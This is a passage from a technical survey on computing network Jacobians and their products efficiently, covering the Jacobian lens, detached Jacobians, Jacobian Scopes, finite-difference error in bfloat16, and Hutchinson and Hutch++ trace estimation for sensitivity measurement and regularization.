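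Ostrow and colleagues also computed exact Jacobians for four real models, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B. For each model they computed 768, from the middle layer at one position to the last layer at the next. The inputs were 57-token excerpts from 96 texts, including encyclopedia articles in six languages, program code, recipes and contracts, with eight positions from each. Because each Jacobian belongs to an individual pair of positions, they could not use the shortcut of injecting everywhere at once. For Qwen3-14B, which has a width of 5,120, this requires about 3.9 million backward passes through half of its layers. They then plotted the 100 largest singular values of each matrix next to those of the mean matrix. In the plots, the values for the mean visibly differ from those for the individual matrices, but the plots don't provide a number that a reader could use as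 a correction.

The mean favours some directions over others in a predictable way. Ostrow and colleagues write the lens's response to a unit step v as a product of three factors:

size of (mean J)v = a × ρ_τ × ρ_c

Here a is the average size of the response over all contexts and later positions. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1. The lag coherence ρ_τ is the share that remains after averaging over later positions, and it is low if the response changes direction from token to token. The context coherence ρ_c is the share that remains after averaging over contexts. A direction with an average response of 10 and coherences of 0.5 and 0.1 has a lens response of 0.5, half that of a direction with a = 1 that acts identically everywhere.

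To test this, they trained two-layer transformers on artificial sequences driven by three hidden variables, and adjusted one of the three factors at a time. The lens generally ranked the variables in the order the theory predicts. In one experiment the variables rotated at different speeds, and the order was right in every training run at the first layer and in all but one at the second. The evidence for the ranking comes only from these small models, but the product formula is exact for any network.

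So a lens will tend to show the topic of a document and miss features that change from word to word, such as grammatical roles. Ostrow and colleagues propose a variant that gives each later position an oscillating weight. In the small models, this variant picked out the variables that rotated at the matching speed. It should need only about twice as many backward passes, because a program can inject one gradient weighted by a cosine and another weighted by a sine.

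In *Lexical Reference Frames*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the directions vary in real models. For a given token, they computed the direction in the hidden state that raises the token's score fastest, separately in many contexts. If a method uses one fixed direction per token and layer, that direction's average cosine with these unit vectors can't exceed the length of their mean. The square of that length is the average cosine between pairs of them. Halfway through OLMo3-7B, an open model with 32 layers, the limit is 0.35, so the directions for the same token in two different contexts have an average cosine of only about 0.12. For SmolLM3-3B, the limit is 0.30.

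At that depth in OLMo3-7B, the Jacobian lens's direction was on average 77 degrees from the context's own direction. Even four layers before the output, the angle was at least 41 degrees. Part of the gap is because Gu and colleagues measure the effect on the prediction at the same position, while the lens also counts later positions. But the limit holds for every fixed direction, so neither more prompts nor a better fitting method would remove most of the gap. Gu and colleagues' alternative runs each hidden state through the remaining layers with a simplified form of attention. It reaches an average cosine of 0.97 at mid-depth, but requires new computation for every state.

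The lens also gives unequal weight to the position pairs in its sum. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured the squared size of the Jacobian for each pair in Qwen3-8B and found that a small share of pairs accounts for most of the total. Many of these pairs link a position to itself or a near neighbour, and the rest involve a few positions that influence, or respond to, many others. When they built the lens from only the largest 20 percent of pairs, the number of places where a missing intermediate word appeared among the top ten tokens rose from 18.7 to 22.1 per prompt. Keeping only 1 percent lowered it to 16.5. An exact filter needs the size of every pair's Jacobian, which the procedure that uses less compute doesn't provide because it adds the pairs together before they can be compared.

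Yan and colleagues also note that if the hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution, the mean Jacobian equals the slope of the best linear prediction of the output from the hidden state. For the function x³ with a standard Gaussian input, both the average derivative and the slope of the best-fitting line are 3. If the input is instead always close to 1 or −1, the average derivative is still about 3, but the best-fitting line has a slope of about 1. Ostrow and colleagues object that the hidden states of transformers are far from Gaussian, with a few activations orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues measured a discrepancy that shrinks towards the output, so this interpretation of the lens is most reliable in late layers.

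### The detached Jacobian

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, changes the derivative further by freezing the gates and normalization as well as attention, and calls the result the detached Jacobian. Like an ordinary Jacobian, it is specific to one prompt, but it is used to write the model's entire computation on that prompt as a sum of matrix multiplications.

The method relies on the fact that the main nonlinear steps of many language models have the form A(x)x, a matrix that depends on the input times the input itself. Golden computes A at the actual input and then treats it as a constant when differentiating:

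- A gated unit such as Swish computes x × σ(x), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) acts as a gate between 0 and 1. The gate becomes a constant.
- Attention computes a weighted sum of vectors that depend linearly on the input. The weights become constants.
- Normalization divides a vector by a measure of its size. The divisor becomes a constant.

If no layer adds a fixed offset, the frozen network is linear. Its Jacobian consists of one d × d matrix J_i⁺ for each input token i, and the output is exactly the sum of J_i⁺ x_i over the token embeddings x_i. Golden confirmed this on several families of open models, up to a compressed version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. The relative error was about 10^−6 in 4-byte arithmetic. A later version of the work, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, reports errors below 10^−13 in 8-byte arithmetic, about as close as rounding allows.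 The ordinary Jacobian, multiplied by the same embeddings, gave a result far from the output.

This accuracy does not extend to sensitivity. For a single Swish unit, the true derivative is σ(x) + xσ(x)(1 − σ(x)), but the detached version keeps only the first term.

| | x = 2 | x = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.762 | −0.238 |
| Detached slope | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| Detached slope × x | 1.762 | −0.238 |
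| True derivative | 1.091 | −0.091 |
| True derivative × x | 2.182 | 0.182 |
| Actual change when x rises by 0.1 | 0.109 | −0.009 |
| Change predicted by detached slope | 0.088 | 0.012 |
| Change predicted by true derivative | 0.109 | −0.009 |

The detached slope reproduces the output at both inputs, but it underestimates the response to a small step by 19 percent at x = 2 and has the wrong sign at x = −2. The true derivative predicts both steps correctly but doesn't reproduce the output. In a normalization layer, doubling the input leaves the output unchanged, so the true Jacobian maps the input vector to zero, while the detached Jacobian maps it to the full output. Golden points out that the detached matrices are valid only at the exact input and change greatly a short distance away.

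A matrix that reproduces the output isn't unique, either. A unit that multiplies two inputs is an example, and the feed-forward blocks of Llama models do essentially this with two projections of their input. At (2, 3) the output is 6. Freezing the first factor gives the row (0, 2), which attributes the whole output to the second input. Freezing the second gives (3, 0), which attributes it all to the first. Both rows reproduce the output exactly, but the true gradient is (3, 2). Someone who uses a detached Jacobian to explain which inputs mattered therefore has to justify the choice of what to freeze on grounds other than exact reconstruction.

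The same caution applies to its rank. Golden measures effective rank as the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. For the first token of 100 short phrases, the average was 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B, and Golden concludes that these models work in extremely low-dimensional subspaces. But a matrix of rank 1 can always turn one given vector into another, so a matrix can reconstruct the output exactly at one input and still have very low rank, however sensitive the model is to other changes. Counting the directions that affect the output requires the singular values of the ordinary Jacobian.

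The two kinds of Jacobian take about the same number of passes. Golden's full computation for an eight-token prompt in Llama 3.2 3B (width 3,072) took about 10 seconds on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

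## Multiplying by the Jacobian or the metric without forming it

An exact Jacobian takes so many passes to compute because it contains the network's response to every direction. Many questions concern only one direction, and one JVP or VJP is enough to answer them.

### The three products

A JVP starts at the input with a direction v. At each layer, the program computes the layer's values as usual and also multiplies the current direction by the layer's derivative. At the output it has both f(x) and Jv.

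To compute a VJP, the program first runs the network forward and stores the activations. It then multiplies the weights u on the outputs by the transposed derivative of the last layer, then of the layer before it, and so on back to the input, which gives J^T u.

To find the metric-vector product Gv = J^T(M(Jv)), the program computes Jv, multiplies it by M and uses the result as the vector in a VJP. The forward run that computes Jv can also store the activations the VJP needs, so the program doesn't need a second forward run.

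The layer from the earlier worked example shows the arithmetic. It computes the sum and the difference of its two inputs, then squares each and halves it. Now add a second layer with outputs y_1 = z_1 + z_2 and y_2 = 2z_2, where z_1 and z_2 are the outputs of the first. At the input (2, 1), with v = (1, 0) and M the identity:

| Stage | Value | JVP (read downwards) | VJP (read upwards) |
|---|---|---|---|
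| Input | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | (20, 4) |
| Sum and difference | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (12, 8) |
| Half the square | (4.5, 0.5) | (3, 1) | (4, 8) |
| Output | (5, 1) | (4, 2) | (4, 2) |

The slope of ½a² is a, so the squaring step multiplies the first number in each column by 3 and the second by 1. The full Jacobian has rows (4, 2) and (2, −2), and G has rows (20, 4) and (4, 8). For v = (1, 0), Gv should equal the first column of G, and the result (20, 4) does.

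Multiplying by the softmax Fisher matrix M doesn't require storing it either. For a change w in the logits, entry i of Mw is p_i(w_i − w̄), where w̄ is the average of w weighted by the probabilities p. For Llama-3-8B, which has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, M would take 66 GB to store, while the formula takes a few hundred thousand operations. In the example, p is (0.982, 0.018), so multiplying by M turns (4, 2) into (0.035, −0.035), and the backward pass turns that into (0.071, 0.141).

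The table shows the computing resources each product requires for the language model used earlier, with a 1,024-token prompt as input and the last hidden state as output.

| Product | Work, in forward passes | Size of the result | Values held in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jv | 2 | 16 KB | those of the current layer |
| J^T u | 2 | 17 MB | activations of all layers |
| Gv | 3 | 17 MB | activations of all layers |

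Three passes take about 4.9 × 10^13 operations, or an eighth of a second on the accelerator assumed earlier, compared with nearly three minutes to compute all of J. For networks of piecewise-linear units such as ReLU, *Fast Jacobian-Vector Product for Deep Networks* (Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2021) reports a JVP method that is on average about twice as fast.

### A JVP from two backward computations

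Some software offers only VJPs. Townsend (2017), in *A new trick*, shows how to get a JVP from them. For a fixed input x, the VJP is a linear function of its weights u, g(u) = J^T u, so the Jacobian of g is J^T. A VJP of g with weights v therefore multiplies v by the transpose of J^T, which gives Jv.

In the example, g(u) = (4u_1 + 2u_2, 2u_1 − 2u_2). Its dot product with v = (1, 0) is 4u_1 + 2u_2, whose gradient with respect to u is (4, 2), the same Jv as before. The gradient doesn't depend on u, so a program can set u to zero.

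How much computation the trick takes depends on the library. In Theano, which compiled a whole calculation before running it, Townsend's test function compiled to the same program as the built-in JVP. In Autograd, which records operations as they run, the trick was much less efficient than a proper forward mode because the program actually has to run the first backward pass. In PyTorch, which also records operations as they run, the trick takes about three passes, compared with two for a JVP, and has to store the activations. Amjad, Lyu and Rodrigues (2020), in *Model-Aware Regularization for Deep Learning Approaches to Inverse Problems*, used the trick to limit the largest singular value of J during training, when most popular libraries had no JVP.

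### Exact, but for one direction

These products apply the chain rule to actual numbers at every step, so the only error is rounding. But each product describes only the chosen direction. In the example, Jv would still be (4, 2) if the second column of J were (200, −200) instead of (2, −2).

For the 224-by-224 image classifier, one JVP gives 1,000 numbers, whereas J contains 150 million. Suppose J stretches one direction by a factor of 100 and ignores all others. A random unit vector in 150,528 dimensions typically has a component of about 1/388 along any given direction, so its measured stretch would be around 0.26. Taking this as the network's sensitivity would underestimate it by a factor of nearly 400, even though the product is exact. Because products are linear, k of them determine the response to every linear combination of the k directions, but not to directions outside their span.

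### Choosing the direction with Jacobian Scopes

One product is enough, without the whole matrix, if the direction is known from the question. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu and colleagues ask which tokens of a prompt influenced a prediction. They choose a direction u in the last hidden state y, run one backward pass and take the length of the resulting gradient at each token's embedding. This length is the furthest a small step in that embedding can move y along u, relative to the size of the step.

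Semantic Scope, Fisher Scope and Temperature Scope differ in their choice of u. Semantic Scope uses the row of the output matrix W for a target token, so it measures influence on that token's logit. Fisher Scope uses the top eigenvector of W^T(diag(p) − pp^T)W, which is the direction in which a small change to y shifts the predicted probabilities most. Temperature Scope uses the direction of y. Lengthening y multiplies all the logits by the same factor, which makes the prediction more confident.

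The choice can reverse the answer. In the two-layer example, treat each input as a token with a one-number embedding and the outputs as logits:

| Question | Direction u | Influence of input 1 | Influence of input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First class's logit | (1, 0) | 4 | 2 |
| Whole distribution | (0.71, −0.71) | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Confidence | (0.98, 0.20) | 4.3 | 1.6 |

Input 1 has more influence on the first logit, but it also raises the second, and softmax cancels any change the two logits share. Input 2 moves the logits in opposite directions, so it changes the probabilities more.

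Fisher Scope is an approximation of a larger quantity. If F_t is the softmax Fisher version of G for token t, and u_i and λ_i are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the matrix above, then

trace of F_t = Σ λ_i × (length of J_t^T u_i)²

and Fisher Scope keeps only the first term. Finding u_1 takes no further passes through the network, though it does take some linear algebra. For Llama-3.2 1B, the model in most of their examples, forming the matrix outright would take about 10^12 operations, roughly four times a forward pass on a 100-token prompt. Multiplying it by a vector takes only about 10^9, and a few such products usually suffice to find the top eigenvector.

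To test the rankings, Liu and colleagues set the embeddings of the highest-scoring 5, 10 and 20 percent of tokens to zero and recorded how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. They used six models and two datasets, one of English passages and one of translations from German. Either Fisher Scope or Temperature Scope did significantly better than the best older gradient method in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. An older method won in one of the other two, and the last was inconclusive. The margins were often small. Lower scores are better, and on the English passages with Llama-3.2 1B, Fisher Scope scored −1.32, the best older method −1.28 and random deletion −0.26.

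Keeping 256 terms of the sum instead of one took 256 backward passes and improved the score only marginally, so one term is enough to rank tokens in that test. The other terms may still be large, because very different values can put tokens in the same order. On a workstation graphics card, a backward pass took 0.027 seconds and the forward pass before it took 0.069 seconds, so the basic method adds about 39% to the time of running the model.

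### Projecting before differentiating

*DV-Lens* (Cui, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looks for the columns of a language model's weight matrices that promote a concept such as music or mathematics. It represents a concept by a vector s, the average of the output-matrix rows for the concept's tokens minus the same average for the other concepts. The direction in a module's output that promotes the concept is J̄^T s, where J̄ is the average Jacobian from that output to the final hidden state.

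The program doesn't need J̄ itself, because the average can wait:

J̄^T s = average over prompts of (J^T s)

Each term on the right is a single VJP. For ten concepts and a model of width 4,096, this takes ten backward passes per prompt instead of 4,096.

The results can also be reused for other concepts. The ten vectors s sum to zero, so they span at most nine dimensions. Let Q be a matrix whose rows are nine perpendicular unit vectors spanning that space. Nine backward passes per prompt then give B = QJ̄, which takes 147 KB per module in 4-byte numbers, compared with 67 MB for the full J̄. Any concept inside the span then needs only one small matrix multiplication and no more passes. For a concept outside the span, B gives only the result for the part of its vector that lies inside. Averaging over prompts also hides variation between contexts, as it does in the Jacobian lens.

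Cui and colleagues compared predicted responses with finite differences in 720 cases from nine models. The predicted sign of a token's logit change was right 98.0 percent of the time. However, only 40.7 percent of the entries in the predicted lists of the 32 most promoted and 32 most suppressed tokens appeared in the measured lists. This overlap rose from 21.4 percent in the earliest layers they sampled to 67.2 percent in the latest. Errors in the finite differences may account for some of the mismatch. Editing weights along the chosen directions changed the model's answer as intended in 30.8 percent of cases on average, compared with 3.1 percent for random edits of the same size.

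### Solving equations in the metric

FRInGe, the image-attribution method of Martino and Tschiatschek, uses many metric-vector products for one answer. Its path leads from the image towards a point where the classifier's prediction is uniform over the classes. To choose each step v, it solves

(G + λI + γL^T L) v = b

where b comes mainly from the gradient towards the next intermediate prediction. The term λI limits the size of the step, and the term with L penalizes steps that look like pixel noise.

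The program uses conjugate gradients, a method that needs only products with the matrix. Each iteration multiplies the matrix by a search direction, moves the current estimate along that direction by the best distance, and derives the next direction from the remaining error. In the two-layer example with λ and γ at zero and b = (24, 12), the solution is (1, 1). The method starts from zero, reaches (1.15, 0.58) after one iteration, and reaches (1, 1) exactly after two. In exact arithmetic, it needs at most one iteration per distinct eigenvalue. For a 1,000-class model with γ = 0, the matrix has at most 1,000 distinct eigenvalues, however many pixels the image has.

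Martino and Tschiatschek stop after 25 iterations, so v generally solves the equations only approximately. If T is the number of steps and P the average number of metric-vector products per step, the cost is

T × (P + 2) × (one forward pass + one backward pass)

With their settings for ResNet-18, T is at most 126. At 25 iterations per step, that comes to roughly 3,500 forward-backward pairs for one image. They timed the method on an H100 accelerator against Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a straight line, here at 300 points:

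| Network | FRInGe, seconds per image | Integrated Gradients | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 43.7 | 1.95 | 22.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 45.0 | 9.53 | 4.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 55.1 | 2.90 | 19.0 |
| Inception-v3 | 159.8 | 14.94 | 10.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 228.2 | 11.59 | 19.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 319.2 | 15.28 | 20.9 |

The pass count explains only part of the difference. In a smaller test on Inception-v3, with much larger steps and at most two iterations per solve, FRInGe used 47.4 metric-vector products per image, or about 67 forward-backward pairs. It took 6.5 seconds, while Integrated Gradients finished 100 pairs in 0.8 seconds. Integrated Gradients can compute its gradients in a batch, but each product in a conjugate-gradient solve depends on the one before. FRInGe also applies the smoothing term inside the solve. The variant that merges all classes but one took 0.59 seconds, but its attributions missed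 the actual change in the logit by 48 percent on average, compared with 5.5 percent for the full method.

It is also unclear how much of FRInGe's quality comes from the metric. On ResNet-18, the full method scored 0.597 on a test of whether attribution sizes match changes in the model's confidence. Without the smoothing terms it scored 0.399, slightly below the 0.414 of a version that used neither smoothing nor G. The pattern was the same on ResNet-50. Most of the gain appeared only with smoothing, but the versions were tuned separately, so the comparison doesn't isolate the metric's effect.

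### When fused kernels have no forward mode

In a language model, a JVP may fail because the model's fused kernels don't support it. These are hand-written programs that do several operations at once on the graphics card, and they provide much of the speed of current models. FlashAttention, the best-known one, computes attention without storing the table of weights between all pairs of tokens. A library can't differentiate such a kernel automatically, so the kernel's programmers have to supply the derivative. They usually supply only one backward pass, which is all that training needs.

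VJPs therefore work, but a JVP needs a separate rule that often doesn't exist. The two-backward trick needs a backward kernel that the library can differentiate again, and this is often missing too. The same gap affects Hessian-vector products, which JAX's *Autodiff Cookbook* computes by differentiating a directional derivative.

In PyTorch releases up to 2025, the fused attention kernels had neither a forward-mode rule nor a rule for differentiating the backward pass, and a JVP through them raised an error. PyTorch's plain attention and built-in layer normalization support both, but fused normalization kernels from other packages often have only a backward pass. JAX supports forward and reverse mode for ordinary array operations. But it raises an error for a JVP through a function with a hand-written reverse rule (custom_vjp), which fused attention kernels typically have. Support changes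 between releases, so it is worth trying a JVP on a single attention layer before planning a large computation.

The simplest remedy is to switch to plain attention, which is slower and uses more memory. For a 1,024-token prompt, the attention weights of one Llama-3-8B layer take 134 MB in 4-byte numbers. A JVP computation stores these weights and their derivatives for only one layer at a time. A metric-vector product also needs a backward pass, which requires storing the attention weights of all 32 layers, 4.3 GB in total. At 8,192 tokens, that total rises to 275 GB, and the program needs checkpointing.

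The two-backward trick avoids this problem if the kernel's backward pass consists of ordinary array operations, because the library can then differentiate it. Finite differences work with any kernel because they only require running the network forward. They also work when there is no known formula to differentiate. In *Jacobian Regularization Stabilizes Long-Term Integration of Neural Differential Equations*, Janvier, Salomon and Meunier (2026) use them to match a network's derivatives to those of a physical system known only from recorded trajectories.

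### The error of a finite difference

A central finite difference runs the network at two points on either side of the input. Expanding f around x, the constant terms and the second derivatives cancel:

[f(x + hv) − f(x − hv)] / 2h = Jv + (h²/6) f‴ + …

Here f‴ is the third derivative along v. The truncation error therefore grows as the square of the step h. Rounding works the other way. If each value of f has a relative error of up to ε, the machine precision, the difference can be wrong by 2ε|f|, and dividing by 2h makes this ε|f|/h. Together,

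error ≈ h²|f‴|/6 + ε|f|/h

The error is smallest when h³ = 3ε|f|/|f‴|, so the best step grows as the cube root of ε. The error at that step is h²|f‴|/2, which grows as ε to the power two thirds, so a central difference keeps about two thirds of the digits. Griewank's warning about losing half the digits applies to a one-sided difference, which compares f(x + hv) with f(x).

With |f| and its derivatives along v all equal to 1, the numbers are:

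| Arithmetic | ε | Best central step | Central error | Best one-sided error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 1.1 × 10^−16 | 6.9 × 10^−6 | 2.4 × 10^−11 | 2.1 × 10^−8 |
| 32-bit | 6.0 × 10^−8 | 0.0056 | 1.6 × 10^−5 | 4.9 × 10^−4 |
| bfloat16 | 0.0039 | 0.23 | 0.026 | 0.125 |

Bfloat16 is the 16-bit format in which most language models run. Its best step is about forty times larger than the 32-bit one, and using the 32-bit step in bfloat16 would give an error of about 70 percent. The two-layer example behaves the same way. It has no third derivatives, so in exact arithmetic any central step gives Jv = (4, 2). Rounding only the outputs to bfloat16 gives:

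| Step h | Estimate of Jv |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | (3.91, 2.01) |
| 0.01 | (3.13, 2.15) |
| 0.001 | (0, 1.95) |

At the smallest step, both values of the first output round to 5, and its derivative disappears.

Rounding to bfloat16 can also remove the step itself. A step of length h in a direction spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates changes each coordinate by h/64, which is 0.0035 for the best step in the table. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.0078 apart, so a coordinate that starts on one of them rounds back to its original value. Running the two forward passes in 32-bit arithmetic is therefore better, even for a model that normally runs in bfloat16. FlashAttention kernels accept only 16-bit or smaller numbers, but PyTorch has another fused attention kernel that accepts 32-bit ones.

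The table underestimates the error for a deep network, because rounding errors build up from layer to layer and make the effective ε larger than the format's own. The size of f‴ is also unknown in advance, so in practice people try several step sizes and look for a range where the estimate is stable. The h² rule doesn't apply to ReLU networks, whose truncation error comes from the kinks between the two points. If the estimate of Jv is good enough, the program can multiply it by M and finish computing Gv with an ordinary backward pass through the fused kernels.

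## Estimating overall sensitivity with random vectors

A single Jacobian-vector product can miss the direction in which a network is most sensitive. Averaging the squared length of Jv over random directions v gives a measure of overall sensitivity that depends on every entry of J. With suitably scaled directions, this average is the squared Frobenius norm of J, which equals the trace of G when M is the identity. A modest number of products often gives a usable estimate of the average.

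### Hutchinson's estimator

Take a probe vector v whose n entries are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The product v_i v_j then averages 0 for two different entries and 1 for an entry with itself, so only the diagonal of G survives:

average of v^T G v = Σ G_ij × (average of v_i v_j) = Σ G_ii = trace of G

Hutchinson's estimator is the mean of v^T G v over k random probe vectors v. *Hutch++* (Meyer, Musco et al., 2020) credits Girard with the version that uses Gaussian entries and Hutchinson with the version that uses random signs (+1 or −1 with equal probability).

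Each probe needs only v^T G v, which can be computed without forming Gv. When M is the identity, v^T G v is the squared length of Jv, so each probe takes one JVP. With the softmax Fisher matrix, it is the variance of the entries of Jv under the predicted probabilities, which also takes one JVP. When M is the identity, the random vectors can instead be applied at the output. For a random vector u with m entries, the squared length of J^T u averages to the trace of J J^T, which equals the trace of G. This takes one backward pass per probe, so it works with fused kernels that have no forward mode. The square of entry j of J^T u averages to G_jj, the network's total sensitivity to input j, so the same passes also produce a rough sensitivity map over all the pixels.

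The probes need to be random because for any fixed choice of probes, there is a matrix whose important directions barely overlap with them (Epperly, Kressner and Nakatsukasa, *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing*, 2026).

### The variance of one probe

For one Gaussian probe, the variance of v^T G v is 2‖G‖_F², where ‖G‖_F² is the sum of the squared entries of G, or equivalently of its squared eigenvalues. For one probe with random signs, *Generalizing and Improving Jacobian and Hessian Regularization* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2022) gives a variance of 2 Σ G_ij² over the off-diagonal entries only. The diagonal entries add no variance because v_i² is always 1. Averaging k probes divides either variance by k.

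The first worked example, with rows (3, 3) and (1, −1) in J and a trace of 20, shows how much the choice of probe matters:

| Probe | Variance, probing the input | Variance, probing the output |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 656 | 656 |
| Random signs | 256 | 0 |
| Random direction of fixed length √2 | 128 | 128 |

A random-sign probe gives either 36 or 4 at the input, but always gives exactly 20 at the output because J J^T is diagonal. Nie and Suzuki (2026), in *Jacobian-Adaptive Weighting for Stability*, state that random signs have the lowest variance of all unbiased trace estimators. That is true among probes with independent entries, but the fixed-length probe has lower variance in the first column.

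The choice between random signs and Gaussian entries usually matters less in a large network. If the dominant direction spreads evenly over n inputs, the squared diagonal entries of G make up only 1/n of ‖G‖_F², so random signs reduce the variance by only that fraction.

### How many probes are enough

Dividing the standard deviation for k Gaussian probes by the trace gives

relative error = √(2/(k r)), with r = (trace of G)² / ‖G‖_F²

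Here r is an effective rank. It is 1 if only one eigenvalue is nonzero, and it equals the number of nonzero eigenvalues if they are all the same size. The input dimension doesn't appear in the formula.

| r | Probes for 10% error | Probes for 1% error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 20,000 |
| 8 | 25 | 2,500 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 |

Since r is never below 1, the first row is the worst case. *Optimal Stochastic Trace Estimation in Generative Modeling* (2025) states this as a general bound: the variance is at most 2/k times the squared trace.

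These figures are standard deviations, so about a third of estimates will be further off. When r = 1, it takes about 770 probes to get within 10 percent of the true value 95 percent of the time. A proven guarantee requires more probes. *Accurate Trace Estimation with Fewer Random Bits via Recursive TensorSketch* (2026) lists 20 ln(2/δ)/ε² Gaussian probes as sufficient for a relative error of at most ε with a failure probability of at most δ, which is about 7,400 probes for the same target.

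For the language model with a 1,024-token prompt, 200 backward passes take about 8 seconds on the accelerator assumed earlier, and the exact Jacobian takes nearly three minutes. The saving is smaller for ResNet-18, where 512 backward passes give J exactly, while 512 random probes would leave an error of about 6 percent if one direction dominates. To reach an error of 1 percent, the exact computation needs fewer passes than plain random probing for both networks, unless r is fairly large.

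### Hutch++

When a few eigenvalues dominate, they also cause most of the variance. Hutch++ computes their contribution exactly and uses random probes only for the rest:

1. Multiply G by s random vectors and find perpendicular unit vectors q_1 to q_s that span the results. Multiplying by G stretches the sensitive directions most, so the span lies close to them.
2. Compute q_i^T G q_i for each of these vectors and add the results. This is the exact trace of G within the span.
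3. Take s new random vectors, remove the part of each that lies in the span, and apply Hutchinson's estimator to what is left.

Meyer and colleagues prove that the number of matrix-vector products needed for a relative error ε grows as 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² for the plain estimator. They also prove that, up to a logarithmic factor, no method based on such products can do better on every matrix.

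Two made-up spectra with 1,000 nonzero eigenvalues show when the extra products pay:

| Eigenvalues of G | Error with 9 plain probes | Error of Hutch++ with 9 products |
|---|---|---|
| One of 90 and 999 of 0.01 | 42% | 0.26% |
| 1,000 equal ones | 1.5% | 2.6% |

In the first case, three products are enough to find the dominant direction, and the remainder is small and evenly spread. In the second, there is no dominant direction, so six of the nine products contribute almost nothing. Hutch++ is therefore worth using when r is small and the estimate must be accurate to within a few percent.

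The first step needs full products with G, but the other two need only squared lengths. After the shared forward run, nine products take about 12 passes. Running the method on J J^T gives the same trace but stores vectors of length m, which take 16 KB each for the language model instead of 17 MB.

Later variants use the products more efficiently. *XTrace* (2023) devotes half of them to finding the span and half to computing the exact part, then uses each original random vector to probe for what the others missed. It also estimates its own error. *Improved variants of the Hutch++ algorithm for trace estimation* (2021) describes a version that continues until it reaches a requested tolerance. The paper's other version, Nyström++, works for matrices without negative eigenvalues, such as G, and needs only one round of products, so a program can run them all in one batch.

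Subtracting an approximation whose trace is known is a general technique, and *Make the most of what you have* (2025) notes that low-rank approximations have worked best so far. The approximation could also be the metric B at a nearby input, if its exact trace is already known. Subtracting B removes a share of the variance equal to the squared cosine between G and B, treated as vectors, according to a formula in *It's all In the (Exponential) Family* (2026). For example, a cosine of 0.9 removes 81 percent. But each probe then needs a JVP at both inputs, so the method reduces total computation only if it removes more than half the variance.

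### Using function values only

Scarvelis and Solomon (2024), in *Nuclear Norm Regularization for Deep Learning*, estimate the squared Frobenius norm without computing derivatives. They add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every input, run the network again, and divide the squared change in the output by σ². They show (Theorem 3.2) that the average is close to ‖J‖_F² for small σ.

As printed, the theorem allows an error of order σ² before the division, which would be as large as the quantity itself. The proof contains a smaller remainder, of third order in the noise, so the estimator is sound. For a smooth network the bias is smaller still, because the third-order terms cancel between v and −v:

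average of |f(x + σv) − f(x)|²/σ² = ‖J‖_F² + σ² × average of [¼|b(v)|² + ⅓ (Jv)·c(v)] + …

Here b(v) and c(v) are the second and third derivatives of the outputs along v. In the worked example, c is zero and the average is 20 + 6σ². The bias is 0.3 percent with σ = 0.1 and 30 percent with σ = 1, so the estimate of stretching includes some bending. Using half the difference between f(x + σv) and f(x − σv) removes the b term but requires a second run for each probe.

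The right σ also depends on the input dimension n, because the noise moves the input by about σ√n. With 150,528 pixel values, a σ of 0.01 gives a step of length 3.9. If σ is too small, rounding error dominates the estimate, as with any finite difference.

A JVP takes about as much arithmetic as the method's extra forward run, although Scarvelis and Solomon motivate the method by the computation JVPs require. The method helps mainly in training, because a penalty on Jv requires differentiating through the JVP itself, while the method's penalty needs only ordinary backpropagation. The method also works with any kernel, and its variance over probes is about the same as Hutchinson's.

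One paper uses the estimator to penalize the sum of the singular values of J, which encourages a network to respond to changes in only a few input directions. It proves that, for a network with two consecutive parts, penalizing half the sum of the squared Frobenius norms of the parts' Jacobians leads to the same optimum. The paper also applies the method to train an image denoiser without clean images, using one noise sample per step. The denoiser scored 23.10 decibels on a standard measure of image quality for ImageNet pictures with heavy noise, compared with 23.37 for a denoiser trained on clean images.

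### One probe per training step

Penalizing input derivatives during training goes back to Drucker and LeCun, who penalized the gradient of the loss in 1991. In 2017 Sokolić and colleagues penalized the full Jacobian of a classifier, which took one backward pass per class. That same year, Varga and colleagues replaced the full Jacobian with a random projection. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida analysed this method and tested it more thoroughly in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019).

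Hoffman and colleagues draw one random unit vector in the output space for each image. If one direction dominates, an estimate from one such vector, or probe, has a typical error of 122 percent for a ten-class network. But the mean over a batch of 100 similar images is only about 12 percent off, and training averages over thousands of batches. On the MNIST handwritten digits, models trained with one or three probes had nearly the same accuracy and Jacobian Frobenius norm as models trained with the exact penalty. The penalty reduced that norm from 32.9 to 1.1 without lowering test accuracy, and training took about 1.3 times as long. The largest slowdown they saw was about twofold.

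If a probe has unit length, the estimate of the squared norm must be multiplied by the number of outputs. Hoffman and colleagues' pseudocode includes this factor, but their printed formula for several probes omits it. *From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models* (Jukić and Šnajder, 2024), which applies the penalty to hidden states with token embeddings as the input, also omits it from its formula. For a hidden state of width 4,096, the printed formula gives a squared norm 4,096 times too small. In training, a different penalty weight can compensate for the missing factor, but published norms can't be compared directly if only some of them include it.

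Cui, Yan and colleagues argue that the variance is harmful. On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained with the random-probe penalty correctly classified 60.1 percent of clean images and 30.1 percent under a 20-step adversarial attack. Penalizing the largest singular value instead gave about 76 and 46 percent. On CIFAR-100, training with random probes failed completely at the standard penalty strength. However, the two penalties also differ in size and in what they measure. Comparing against an exact Frobenius penalty, which takes only ten backward passes on CIFAR-10, would have shown how much of the gap comes from randomness.

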